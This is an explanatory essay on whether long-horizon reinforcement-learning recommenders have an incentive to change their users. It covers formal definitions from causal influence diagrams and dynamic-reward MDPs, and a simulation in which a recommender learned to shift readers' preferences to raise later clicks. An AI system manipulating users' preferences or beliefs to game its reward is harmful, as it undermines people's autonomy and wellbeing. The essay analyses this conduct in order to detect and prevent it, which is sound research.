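# When Do Long-Horizon Recommender Systems Have an Incentive to Change Their Users?

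## What would it mean for a recommender to tamper with its user?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as news stories, songs or videos, to show a person. A growing number of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In a recommender, the reward is usually engagement, meaning observable behaviour such as clicks, likes or watch time. A program that optimises engagement over many interactions can increase it by getting better at serving the user's tastes, but it may also be able to increase it by changing those tastes. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) gave the name "user tampering" to changing a user's preferences, opinions or beliefs as a means to higher reward.

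Suppose a news app carries both dry reporting and sensational coverage, and one reader clicks on half of the dry stories she sees and three in ten of the sensational ones. Seeing five sensational stories gives her a taste for them, and she then clicks on eight in ten. An app that serves her existing tastes will show her dry stories and get 0.5 clicks per story on average. An app that shows her only sensational stories loses 0.2 clicks on each of the first five, one click in all, and then gains 0.3 on every story after that. It is ahead by the ninth story, with 4.7 clicks to 4.5, and after thirty stories it has 21.5 clicks to 15.

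These numbers are made up, but there are ordinary reasons to expect something like them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, pointed out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content may exist for them or because a strong preference may produce more engagement than a weak one. The team's conference slides used dry journalism and sensationalized news as the two extremes.

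### The recommender as an agent

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. At each step the process is in some state, an agent picks an action, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. "Agent" means only the thing that picks the actions, and a policy is the rule it uses to pick them. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that matters.

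For a recommender, the action is the item or bundle of items it offers, and the reward is engagement. The state is a summary of the interaction history. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a table that counts a user's clicks in each of several content categories over the last hour, six hours, day and so on. The transition function then describes, in effect, how likely this user is to click on what the recommender offers.

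*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013) argued for this model with an example from a shop. A site can suggest a video recorder, which the customer will buy with probability 0.6, or a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5. Suggesting the camera may still be the better policy, because people who buy cameras tend to come back for accessories. The state in the paper's model was the customer's last one to five selections, and a recommendation multiplied the chance of a purchase by a constant greater than one.

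Nobody would call the camera suggestion tampering. The method's appeal is that it accepts less reward now for more later, which is often what a user would want from a good adviser. But an MDP solver can recommend the sensational story for the same reason. It compares sums of reward, and those sums are the same whether later clicks come from a new camera that needs a tripod or from an appetite the reader did not have last week.

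How far ahead the agent optimises is its horizon, $H$, the number of future steps whose reward it counts. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}.$$

An agent with $H = 1$ is myopic, meaning it optimises only the current step's reward. In the news example, an agent does best by showing dry reporting if its horizon is eight stories or fewer, and by showing sensational stories from the start if its horizon is longer.

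Many systems use a discount factor, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, instead of a sharp cut-off. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so distant rewards count for less. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent weighs present and future about equally (*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, 2022). A common conversion gives an "effective horizon" of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), for instance, equates $\gamma = 59/60$ on daily steps with a horizon of 60 days, although the system it describes finally used a fixed 60-day window with no discounting.

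The conversion between discount factor and horizon is rough. If the news app runs without end, going sensational yields more reward when $0.3 + 0.5\gamma^5$ exceeds 0.5, or equivalently when $\gamma$ is above about 0.833. This threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of about six stories, compared with nine under the hard cut-off, because discounting still gives some weight to later stories.

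It also matters what counts as a step and where the sum of rewards ends. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on discounted reward summed over a single session. One component of that reward is the share of an item that the user listened to. In estimates from logged data, the system outperformed alternatives that learn only to predict or imitate good choices. Such an agent optimizes for reward well beyond the next click, but its objective does not count any reward that a change in the listener would bring next month, unless something else in the training brings in later sessions.

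The app records the reader's clicks but not her appetite for sensational news, so we need another variable, the user state $\theta$. It consists of the preferences, opinions and beliefs that drive behaviour and that the recommender does not observe directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends are in the cover photos. The agent's state is identical for both students, but their user states differ, so Alice is more likely to click if the next item is about federal politics.

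*Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* (2016) had already proposed modelling users' actions as the noisy product of hidden states. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define $\theta$ even more broadly, to include emotions and anything else that affects how a person evaluates what the system does.

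An agent can increase engagement by changing the reader's hidden state $\theta$ even if it has no model of the reader's mind. It only needs experience in which histories with five sensational stories tend to lead to more clicks than histories without them. Recommendations affect $\theta$, and $\theta$ affects later engagement, whether or not any part of the program represents $\theta$. The formal literature calls the incentive that can arise along such a causal path an "instrumental control incentive".

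### Four different claims

People who worry about tampering and people who dismiss the worry often conflate four claims: that a recommender changes its users, that it would gain by changing them, that it has learned to do so, and that it does so manipulatively. Evidence for one is usually poor evidence for the others.

The claim that recommenders change users is the easiest to support and the least alarming. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys decades of findings in psychology and economics that preferences shift with age, context, the wording of a question and the act of choosing. People tend to value an option more after they have picked it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Given this evidence, it would be strange if recommendations had no effect.

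*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) shows one such effect directly in an experiment with music. Participants saw a cue about whether they would like or dislike a song, heard the song, and rated it from 1 to 9. The cues changed the ratings, and a "dislike" cue lowered them more when participants trusted the system. This is an effect on preferences, but it would occur even if the system had nothing to gain from it.

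Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users depends on its objective and its surroundings, so we can ask about it before any training. An incentive here means that training would reward the behaviour, not that the system desires or plans it. In the news example, the recommender has an incentive to change the reader over thirty stories, but not over eight with the same reader. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the incentive also depends on how much power the system has. If its outputs barely move people, or move them only at a large loss of engagement, it has no incentive to change them.

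A system can have an incentive and not act on it. The reasons Carroll, Chan and colleagues list are limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence on a merely decent policy. So the claim that a recommender has learned to change its users needs separate evidence about the policy that training produced.

Kasirzadeh and Evans mark this step by distinguishing tampering that is "learnable" from tampering that an algorithm "exploits". They test for exploitation by comparing the policy the agent learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no influence on what users want. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same state, the agent is exploiting its influence. In the news app example, if the reader's interest in sensational stories stayed at three clicks in ten, training would settle on dry reporting, so an app that has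 learned to open with sensational stories is exploiting its influence. Nobody can retrain a deployed system on real users whose wants it can't influence, which is one reason Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for exploitation in a simulation, with made-up readers of political content.

Saying that a recommender manipulates its user is a further claim, and partly a moral one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify existing definitions of manipulation by four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if it reliably acts on its incentives as though it were planning, which does not imply that it has a mind. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't.

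It is harder to decide which influences are harmful. Making organ donation the default raises registrations by relying on inertia, and people disagree about whether this is benign manipulation or a harm to autonomy. A tutoring program that uses reinforcement learning to order mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it would be useless if it did not change their beliefs. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulative. This definition is safe because it misses little, but it classes the tutoring program as manipulative along with the news app.

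User tampering, as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, has a lower threshold than this last one. The change in the user must serve the reward, but the user need not be worse off or unaware of it. Proving that an agent has an incentive to tamper therefore doesn't prove that it manipulates anyone. A finding of "no tampering" also doesn't rule out harm, because a recommender can accidentally push people towards something bad for them through a policy that would be the same if their tastes were fixed.

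### Russell's hypothesis

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Algorithms that select content on social media typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argues that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to learn what people like and show it to them, because a predictable user can be fed items that are nearly sure to get a click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm has an incentive to push users towards the extremes. The consequences Russell lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

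The passage rests on an inference from how learning systems work, though it reads like a report of events. The endnote to its key sentence narrows that inference. Russell writes there that a simple supervised learner, which only predicts clicks from past examples, may not have the effect unless the company also uses A/B testing (running rival versions on different users and keeping the winner). Reinforcement learning will have the effect if the algorithm works with some representation of the user's state, and a history of interactions counts as one. The endnote cites no measurements of users.

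This was a hypothesis about what certain learning systems would do. It combined two of the four claims, that systems can gain by changing their users and that they have learned to do so, and then attributed large political events to the result.

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell says, but doubted that existing ones did. The poster argued that making a person more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it might be hard to detect amid noise or the much larger gain from matching content to the person's existing tastes. In an example close to the camera one, the poster noted that introducing someone to a new video channel makes later clicks more likely, but may do so by giving them information, without changing what they want. One commenter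 pointed to Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, which would at least in theory create the incentive, though the commenter could not tell how far ahead the system planned.

Three years after the book, Carroll and Dragan's team, which included Russell, wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, still states as fact that click-maximising algorithms learn to make people more predictable, but it says only that this "may be contributing" to polarization, which is much easier to defend.

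Whether the hypothesis holds for a given system depends on four kinds of assumptions, and the news reader example shows that each can change the answer. One concerns user dynamics, or how people change in response to what they see. If it took twenty sensational stories to build the appetite instead of five, thirty sensational stories would bring in 14 clicks against 15 for dry reporting, so the agent would have no incentive to build it. Another concerns reward. An agent that scored every story by the reader's original taste would value thirty sensational stories at 9 clicks, however eagerly she had come to click on them. Another concerns the horizon, which has to reach the ninth story for sensational stories to bring in more clicks than dry reporting.

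The learning process also has to be able to find the better policy. If no reader in the training data saw more than four sensational stories, the data contain no evidence of the jump that makes the fifth worth showing. But a company may still find the jump if it A/B tests several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the most clicks at the end of the month.

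## How can a formal model show an incentive to change the user?

We could find the news app's incentive by adding up clicks because we made up every number in the example. For a real recommender, nobody knows how many sensational stories it takes to change a reader, or how often she would click afterwards. Researchers have therefore looked for definitions that state the exact conditions a system and its users must meet for an incentive to exist, and for ways to check those conditions with less information.

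One line of work draws the problem as a causal influence diagram (CID), a graph of what affects what. Sometimes the graph alone can rule out an incentive. A later line of work extends the MDP so that the user's preferences can change, and compares how they change with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. The two approaches define the incentive differently, and some systems meet one definition but not the other.

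### Posts, opinions and clicks

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns reward when the user clicks. The posts can affect the user's opinion, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the opinion. The simplest diagram has nodes $D$ for the posts, $O$ for the opinion and $U$ for the clicks, with arrows $D \to O$, $O \to U$ and $D \to U$.

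$D$ is a decision node, which represents the agent's choice. $U$ is a utility node, which represents what the agent maximises, and no arrow may leave it. Every other node is a structure node, and here $O$ is the only one. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it chooses, while all other arrows represent causal influence. The arrows may not form a loop, so if a user's opinion shapes the choice of posts and then changes because of them, the diagram needs separate nodes for the opinion before and after. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same format for another problem, getting an AI system to report what it knows.

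To calculate anything, we have to add numbers to the graph, which turns it into a structural causal influence model (SCIM). In a SCIM, every node except the decision has a structural function, a rule that computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from a random variable of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts are either political or apolitical. The function for $O$ is that a political post leaves the user stirred up and an apolitical one leaves her calm. The function for $U$ uses the roll of a ten-sided die as its random variable. A stirred-up user clicks on a political post if the roll is 7 or less, and a calm user clicks on it if the roll is 3 or less. Any user clicks on an apolitical post if the roll is 5 or less.

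The decision node has no function that determines its value until the agent has a policy. The best policy here is to show the political post, which gets 0.7 clicks on average, compared with 0.5 for the apolitical one.

To see how much the opinion contributes to that 0.7, we change the opinion and keep the post fixed. An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and keeps all the other functions. Let $O_d$ be the opinion the user would have if we intervened to show her post $d$, so that $O_{\text{apolitical}}$ is "calm". The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ is the clicks we would get if the user saw the post the policy chose but had the opinion that post $d$ would have given her. When $d$ = apolitical, a calm user sees a political post and clicks with probability 0.3. If the die shows a 5, the user clicks in the actual case but not in the counterfactual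 one.

A log of clicks could not contain that 0.3, because in this example nobody is calm after seeing a political post. The same log would also fit a diagram with no arrow from opinion to clicks, in which political posts are simply more popular. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example of such a pair in an appendix. Both diagrams imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only one represents the incentive correctly. Drawing the diagram therefore takes causal knowledge that engagement data may not supply. Everitt and colleagues point out that the system's designers already have some of this knowledge, because they choose the agent's objective.

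### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable $X$ when its effect on $X$ changes the utility it obtains through $X$. Everitt and colleagues define this with the nested counterfactual. There is an ICI on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D],$$

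where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides and $d$ is an alternative decision. An earlier version of the definition, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, by Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), spells out the quantifiers. For each optimal policy there must be some observation that occurs with positive probability, and some alternative $d$, for which the two sides differ.

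In our example, the agent observes nothing, and its only optimal policy is to show the political post. The left-hand side of the definition is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 0.7. Because they differ, there is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the user's opinion.

The words "every optimal policy" exclude influence that the agent could do equally well without. Suppose that users clicked on apolitical posts with probability 0.7 whatever their mood. Showing apolitical posts would then also be optimal, and clicks on them would not depend on whether users were stirred up. There would therefore be no ICI on opinion, even though an agent that showed political posts would still get 0.4 of its 0.7 expected clicks by stirring users up.

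The inequality also covers cases that few people would call an incentive. Suppose that political posts stir users up and so put them off a little, lowering the probability of a click from 0.8 to 0.7. An apolitical post gets a click with probability 0.5, so the agent still shows the political one. The two sides of the inequality are now 0.8 and 0.7, which makes this an ICI on opinion, even though the agent would get more clicks if its posts had no effect on opinion. An ICI shows that the influence affects the reward, but we have to compare the two values to see whether it raises or lowers it.

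### What the graph can rule out

The main result about ICIs, Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives*, can be applied without numbers. A diagram with one decision admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path (one whose arrows all point the same way) from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

One half of the proof shows that there can be no ICI without such a path. If there is no path from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$ and the two sides of the definition are equal. If there is no path from $X$ to $U$, changing $X$ does not change the utility, so the two sides are again equal. This argument works for any policy and any numbers we put on the graph.

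The other half shows that if there is a path, some set of numbers produces an ICI. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every node along the path copy the value of the node before it, and set everything else to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had after the decision 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. This change in $X$ changes the utility, so there is an ICI on $X$.

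Saying that a graph "admits" an incentive means only that at least one model with that graph has the incentive. In the model used in the proof, the user's opinion exactly copies the last post and fully determines what the user clicks. Other models can share the same graph. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this for the diagram of an MDP, which leaves open both the form of the mechanisms and the distribution of the random variables. Basic results about causal graphs have the same asymmetry. Two variables that the graph separates are independent in every compatible distribution, while two that it connects are only guaranteed to be dependent in at least one.

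The path $D \to O \to U$ runs through opinion, so the posts diagram admits an ICI on opinion. But the graph does not show how strong the incentive is or in which direction the agent would change opinion. If a calm user clicked on the political post with probability 0.69 instead of 0.3, there would still be an ICI, but the agent would gain one click per hundred posts. If she clicked with probability exactly 0.7, there would be no ICI. And if calm users clicked on apolitical posts with probability 0.75 and stirred-up users with probability 0.4, the agent would show apolitical posts and gain by keeping people calm. The graph has the same three arrows in all of these cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives.

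The theorem is more informative about variables that are not on such a path. A fuller version of the diagram also includes the user's original opinions and the algorithm's model of them. The only nodes on a path from the decision to the clicks are the influenced opinions and the clicks themselves, so the agent can have no ICI on the original opinions. A definition from 2019 got this wrong by counting an incentive wherever the agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. Carey and colleagues observe that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

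To prove that a recommender has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinion, designers have to remove an arrow from the causal path that runs from posts through opinion to reward. They can do little about the effect of posts on opinions, so Carey and colleagues suggest changing what the agent is rewarded for, such as predicted clicks instead of real ones. They also warn that an incentive on one variable can act as a proxy for an incentive on another. Suppose we split the opinion node into "mood" and "political views", and only mood affects clicks. The recommender would have no ICI on political views. But if the posts that work on people's mood also change their views, the recommender will choose the same posts as it would with an incentive on views.

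### From one decision to many

The definition and the theorem cover diagrams with a single decision, whereas a recommender chooses repeatedly. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. When the news app has thirty stories to show, the best policy is to show only sensational ones, which gets 21.5 clicks. In the nested counterfactual, the app still shows only sensational stories, but the reader's taste stays as dry reporting would have left it, and she clicks 9 times. So there is an ICI on her taste. With only eight stories, the best policy is dry reporting. Assuming that an appetite for sensational news would not affect how often she clicks on dry stories, the app gets 4 clicks with or without that appetite, so there is no ICI.

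The other way is to analyse one decision and fix the policy for the later ones, which then become structure nodes with functions like any others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do this in *MONA*, where they analyse reinforcement learning one action at a time. Their theorem states that an agent trained on the sum of its rewards has a control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards. Strictly, the graph admits these incentives but does not guarantee them, since an agent in an MDP whose reward never varies has no reason to control anything. They use the result to argue for short-sighted training.

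Whether there is an ICI can depend on which later policy we fill in. Suppose the agent shows two posts. The user clicks on the first with probability 0.5 whatever it is, but a political one leaves her stirred up for the second. As before, she then clicks on a political post with probability 0.7 if she is stirred up and 0.3 if she isn't, and on an apolitical post with probability 0.5 either way. If the second post will be apolitical, the agent expects 1.0 clicks whichever post it shows first, so her opinion makes no difference and there is no ICI on it. If the second post will be political, the agent expects 1.2 clicks after a political first post and 0.8 after an apolitical one, so there is an ICI. The natural solution is to fill in the best later policy, which here is to show a political post. But for a realistic recommender, finding the best policy means solving most of the problem before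 analysing it.

Researchers who study diagrams with several decisions call this kind of dependence "strategic reliance". *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) takes the idea from Koller and Milch's work on models with several agents and applies it to SCIMs. A decision strategically relies on a later one if changing the rule for the later decision can make an optimal rule for the earlier one no longer optimal. The opening post relies on the next one because an apolitical opening is optimal before an apolitical post but not before a political one. Koller and Milch found graphical tests for such reliance, and an algorithm that uses them to solve for all the decisions efficiently. The reliance structure shows which decisions to solve together, but it does not by itself extend Theorem 18. Carroll and colleagues refer readers to a 2023 paper by Everitt and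 others for possible extensions of the incentive definitions to several decisions.

### A model in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues start from the MDP, which has repeated decisions built in. An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has one for every state the user could be in, and it consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

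$\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the usual states and actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of possible user states. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next user state, so it describes how the agent's actions change the user. $R_\theta$ scores what happens from the point of view of a user in state $\theta$, so the same recommendation can score high when a person is in one state and low when they are in another.

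In one of the paper's examples, a user called Bob has two possible states. In his natural state, he does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Whenever the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

Bob's two versions disagree about which policy is best, so the DR-MDP alone does not determine the best policy. We also have to choose an objective, which specifies whose scores count at which step. For recommenders that maximise clicks as they come in, the closest objective is "real-time reward", which scores each step by the user's preferences at that step. Once we choose an objective, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, although its state may have to include the history.

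Carroll and colleagues then ask how the user would have changed without the system. They assume that there is an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of user states over the horizon. The "natural reward evolution" is the probability distribution of this sequence under the inaction policy. A policy $\pi$ influences the user if it leads to a different distribution:

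$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it alters the natural evolution of the user's reward. If no policy can alter that evolution, the paper calls the user's reward "uninfluenceable", and no objective can create an influence incentive.

Growing older or getting bored with a topic is not influence under this definition if it would have happened anyway. But a system can influence someone by keeping them the same. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and the system keeps showing him conspiracy content, his user state never changes, but under inaction he would have returned to his natural state after one step.

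The comparison also covers the whole sequence of user states, not just the last one, so making a change happen a week earlier counts too. The ICI doesn't specify a direction of change, so the paper uses a separate working definition for that: there is an incentive to influence the user "towards" a state if that state is the most likely final one under any optimal policy but not under inaction.

### Where the definitions come apart

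Any DR-MDP with a chosen objective has a corresponding SCIM, so we can apply both definitions to the same system. The thirty-story news app satisfies both. There is an ICI on the reader's taste, and every optimal policy gives her a taste she would not have acquired if the app had shown her nothing.

Now suppose an app gains by preserving trust. It shows a reader either an honest headline, which she clicks with probability 0.5, or clickbait, which she clicks with probability 0.8. Clickbait destroys her trust in the app. The app later shows her another story, which she clicks with probability 0.6 if she still trusts the app and 0.1 if she does not. The optimal policy is to show the honest headline, which yields 1.1 expected clicks in total, compared with 0.9 for clickbait. If the app showed the honest headline but the reader had the level of trust that clickbait would have left, the expected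 total would fall to 0.6. The app therefore has an ICI on trust. But it has no influence incentive, because the reader's trust is intact under the optimal policy and would also have been intact if the app had sent her nothing.

An app can also have an influence incentive without an ICI on opinion, when it shifts opinion only as a side effect. Suppose a publisher pays an app 2 cents for displaying a political story and 1 cent for displaying an apolitical one, whether or not anybody reads them, and political stories change readers' opinions. The app earns the most by showing political stories, so every optimal policy makes opinions evolve differently than they would under inaction, and the app therefore has an influence incentive. It cannot have an ICI on opinion because no arrow runs from opinion to payment.

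| Case | Reward under the best policy | Reward with the user state the alternative would have produced | ICI on the user state? | Influence incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News app, thirty stories | 21.5 clicks | 9 clicks | Yes | Yes |
| News app, eight stories | 4 clicks | 4 clicks | No | No |
| App that preserves trust | 1.1 clicks | 0.6 clicks | Yes | No |
| App paid per display | 2 cents | 2 cents | No | Yes |

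Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that ICIs ignore side effects, even when every optimal policy has them. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include side effects. They argue that earlier work tended to assume that accidental influence is more innocuous than influence that serves the reward. This assumption is reasonable if the user state is "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed by side effects when no one is trying to change it, but they doubt that recommender users are stable in this sense. Their argument is a good one from the user's point of view, since a change in the user's opinions affects the user whether or not it was accidental.

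However, the broader definition also covers harmless influence. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ include beliefs, and they count any difference between the two distributions, however small. A weather app that tells people it will rain changes their beliefs. If its reward depends on useful forecasts, every optimal policy changes beliefs in this way, so the app has an influence incentive. Most systems worth using will have one too, so finding one is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

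Neither definition matches user tampering, which requires both that the user changes and that the change is a means to higher reward. The app that preserves trust does not change the user, and the app paid per display does not profit from the change. Meeting both definitions is not enough either. The political post that put people off by stirring them up, reducing clicks from 0.8 to 0.7, meets the definition of an ICI. It also meets that of an influence incentive, because the user would have stayed calm if the agent had done nothing. But the agent loses clicks through the change, so this is not tampering. To identify tampering, we also have to know whether the change raises or lowers the reward.

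### What counts as doing nothing

An influence incentive is always relative to the inaction policy, and what counts as inaction for a recommender is not obvious. It could be an empty screen, a chronological feed, or last year's algorithm. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues take ordinary news as the default, reasoning that a site like Reddit would serve it by ranking posts by upvotes. They call this choice "somewhat arbitrary".

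The choice of baseline can determine whether we find an influence incentive. We found none for the app that preserves trust because we compared it with an app that sends nothing. Suppose the baseline is instead a feed full of clickbait, which would have destroyed the reader's trust. Her trust now evolves differently under the honest policy than under the baseline, so the app has an influence incentive, even though its behaviour and its readers are the same. The app also has an influence incentive if we keep the silent baseline but suppose that people slowly lose trust in an app they never hear from.

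Showing a reader an empty screen is not neutral either, because she will probably open another app, and her "natural" evolution then includes that app's effects on her. The natural evolution is only a point of comparison, and it need not be good for her or free of manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is hard to ground in practice, but they think it is still useful for theory and note that several earlier studies have approximated it. They conclude that designers should be even more careful about influence when it is especially hard to say what inaction would be. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell us which of two baselines to use when they lead to opposite conclusions. The ICI avoids this problem because it compares the agent's decision with other decisions open to it, none of which has to be inaction. But it needs a nested counterfactual, such as the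 calm user looking at a political post, which nobody may ever have observed.

### From incentives to intentions

Both definitions describe what every optimal policy has in common, so they miss an important case in which only some optimal policies change the user. We can build one from an example in *The Reasons that Agents Act* by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024). A recommender knows whether a viewer wants comedy or drama, and can show him either what he wants or addictive content. He watches in both cases, so both policies are optimal. Suppose we add that addictive content leaves him hooked. There is no ICI on being hooked and no influence incentive, because one of the optimal policies gives him what he wants and leaves him unchanged. Training could still produce the policy that gets him hooked.

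Ward and colleagues define intention for the policy an agent actually follows. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were sure to burn without it.

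Intention and an ICI have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to utility. But an agent can have an ICI on a user's opinion without intending to stir her up, and identifying tampering requires this distinction. In the version with two posts, where the next post will be political, an apolitical opening that was also guaranteed to stir the user up would lead to 1.2 clicks. The political opening leads to the same number, so the agent intends to stir her up. In the version where political posts put people off, an apolitical post with the same guarantee would lead to only 0.5 clicks, compared with 0.7 for the political one. The agent therefore does not intend to stir her up, although it has an ICI on her opinion.

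This definition depends on the agent's own model of the world, which is hard to inspect in a trained system. So Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions are equivalent if the agent stays optimal under every such intervention and picks one policy over another only when that policy gives it strictly more utility.

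In one trial of the test, a user told the language model GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to take the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get him an ambulance, because its advice changed once one was already coming.

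A similar test for a recommender would check whether it stops showing provocative posts to people who are already provoked and will stay that way. The test doesn't require access to the recommender's reward or code, but someone must be able to fix the user's state from outside, which is much easier in a simulation than on a live platform. The formal results on intention also cover only a single decision, and Ward and colleagues leave extending them to several decisions for future work.

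## What does the user-tampering analysis show about reinforcement-learning recommenders?

Kasirzadeh and Evans applied causal influence diagrams to recommenders in general, then trained a small recommender on simulated readers of political posts. It learned to show right-wing posts to left-wing readers. They rarely clicked on these posts, but seeing them made the readers click more often on left-wing posts later. The work appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2023.

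### From a recommendation to a later click

The usual diagram of an MDP has three nodes for each step $x$: the state $S_x$, the recommendation $A_x$ and the reward $R_x$. Only $S_x$ and $A_x$ affect the next state $S_{x+1}$. The reward depends on whether the user clicked, which can be determined by comparing $S_x$ with $S_{x+1}$.

The students Alice and Bob have identical click histories but different reasons for clicking, so something outside this diagram must also affect the next state. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the hidden user state $\theta_x$, with an arrow from $\theta_x$ to $S_{x+1}$. They also draw an arrow from $A_x$ to $\theta_{x+1}$, because what people read may affect what interests them afterwards. They do not claim to know what this effect is.

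The two arrows create a path from a recommendation to a later reward:

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}.$$

Suppose the app shows Alice an article about a protest, and reading it makes her more interested in politics. She is then more likely to click on the next political article, and the agent gets a reward if she does. The change in her interests can also affect rewards many steps later through longer causal paths. It can't affect $R_x$, the reward for the protest article itself, because whether Alice clicks on that article depends on the interests she already had.

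Because the path exists, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $\theta$. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the stronger conclusion that the agent has an "instrumental goal" of changing $\theta$. An agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its expected reward. A graph does not show whether influence raises or lowers reward, so the conclusion also requires the premise that some available recommendation would change the user in a way that leads to more clicks.

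The diagram covers a wide range of systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a survey of the research literature to argue that nearly all recommenders based on reinforcement learning keep a record of user behaviour in the state and take their reward from engagement. Designers can't drop the record, because without it the agent could not learn how one recommendation affects the success of the next. Adding reading time to the reward complicates the diagram but leaves both arrows in place. The paper also argues that known remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function, do not apply to user tampering.

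### Learnable and exploited tampering

Definition 1 says, roughly, that tampering is learnable when the agent's causal diagram contains an instrumental goal of influencing $\theta$. Definition 2 is the formal version of the test for exploitation. With $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi_{\text{cut}}$ for the one that the same training would produce if recommendations could not affect preferences, the agent exploits tampering if

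$$\pi(s) \neq \pi_{\text{cut}}(s)$$

for at least one state $s$.

Tampering can be learnable without being exploited. The eight-story news app has the same causal path as the thirty-story one but gains nothing by using it, and training can miss a tampering policy that would increase reward. Almost every reinforcement-learning recommender satisfies Definition 1, including those that would never gain from changing their users, so most of the evidence about a particular system has to come from testing it against Definition 2.

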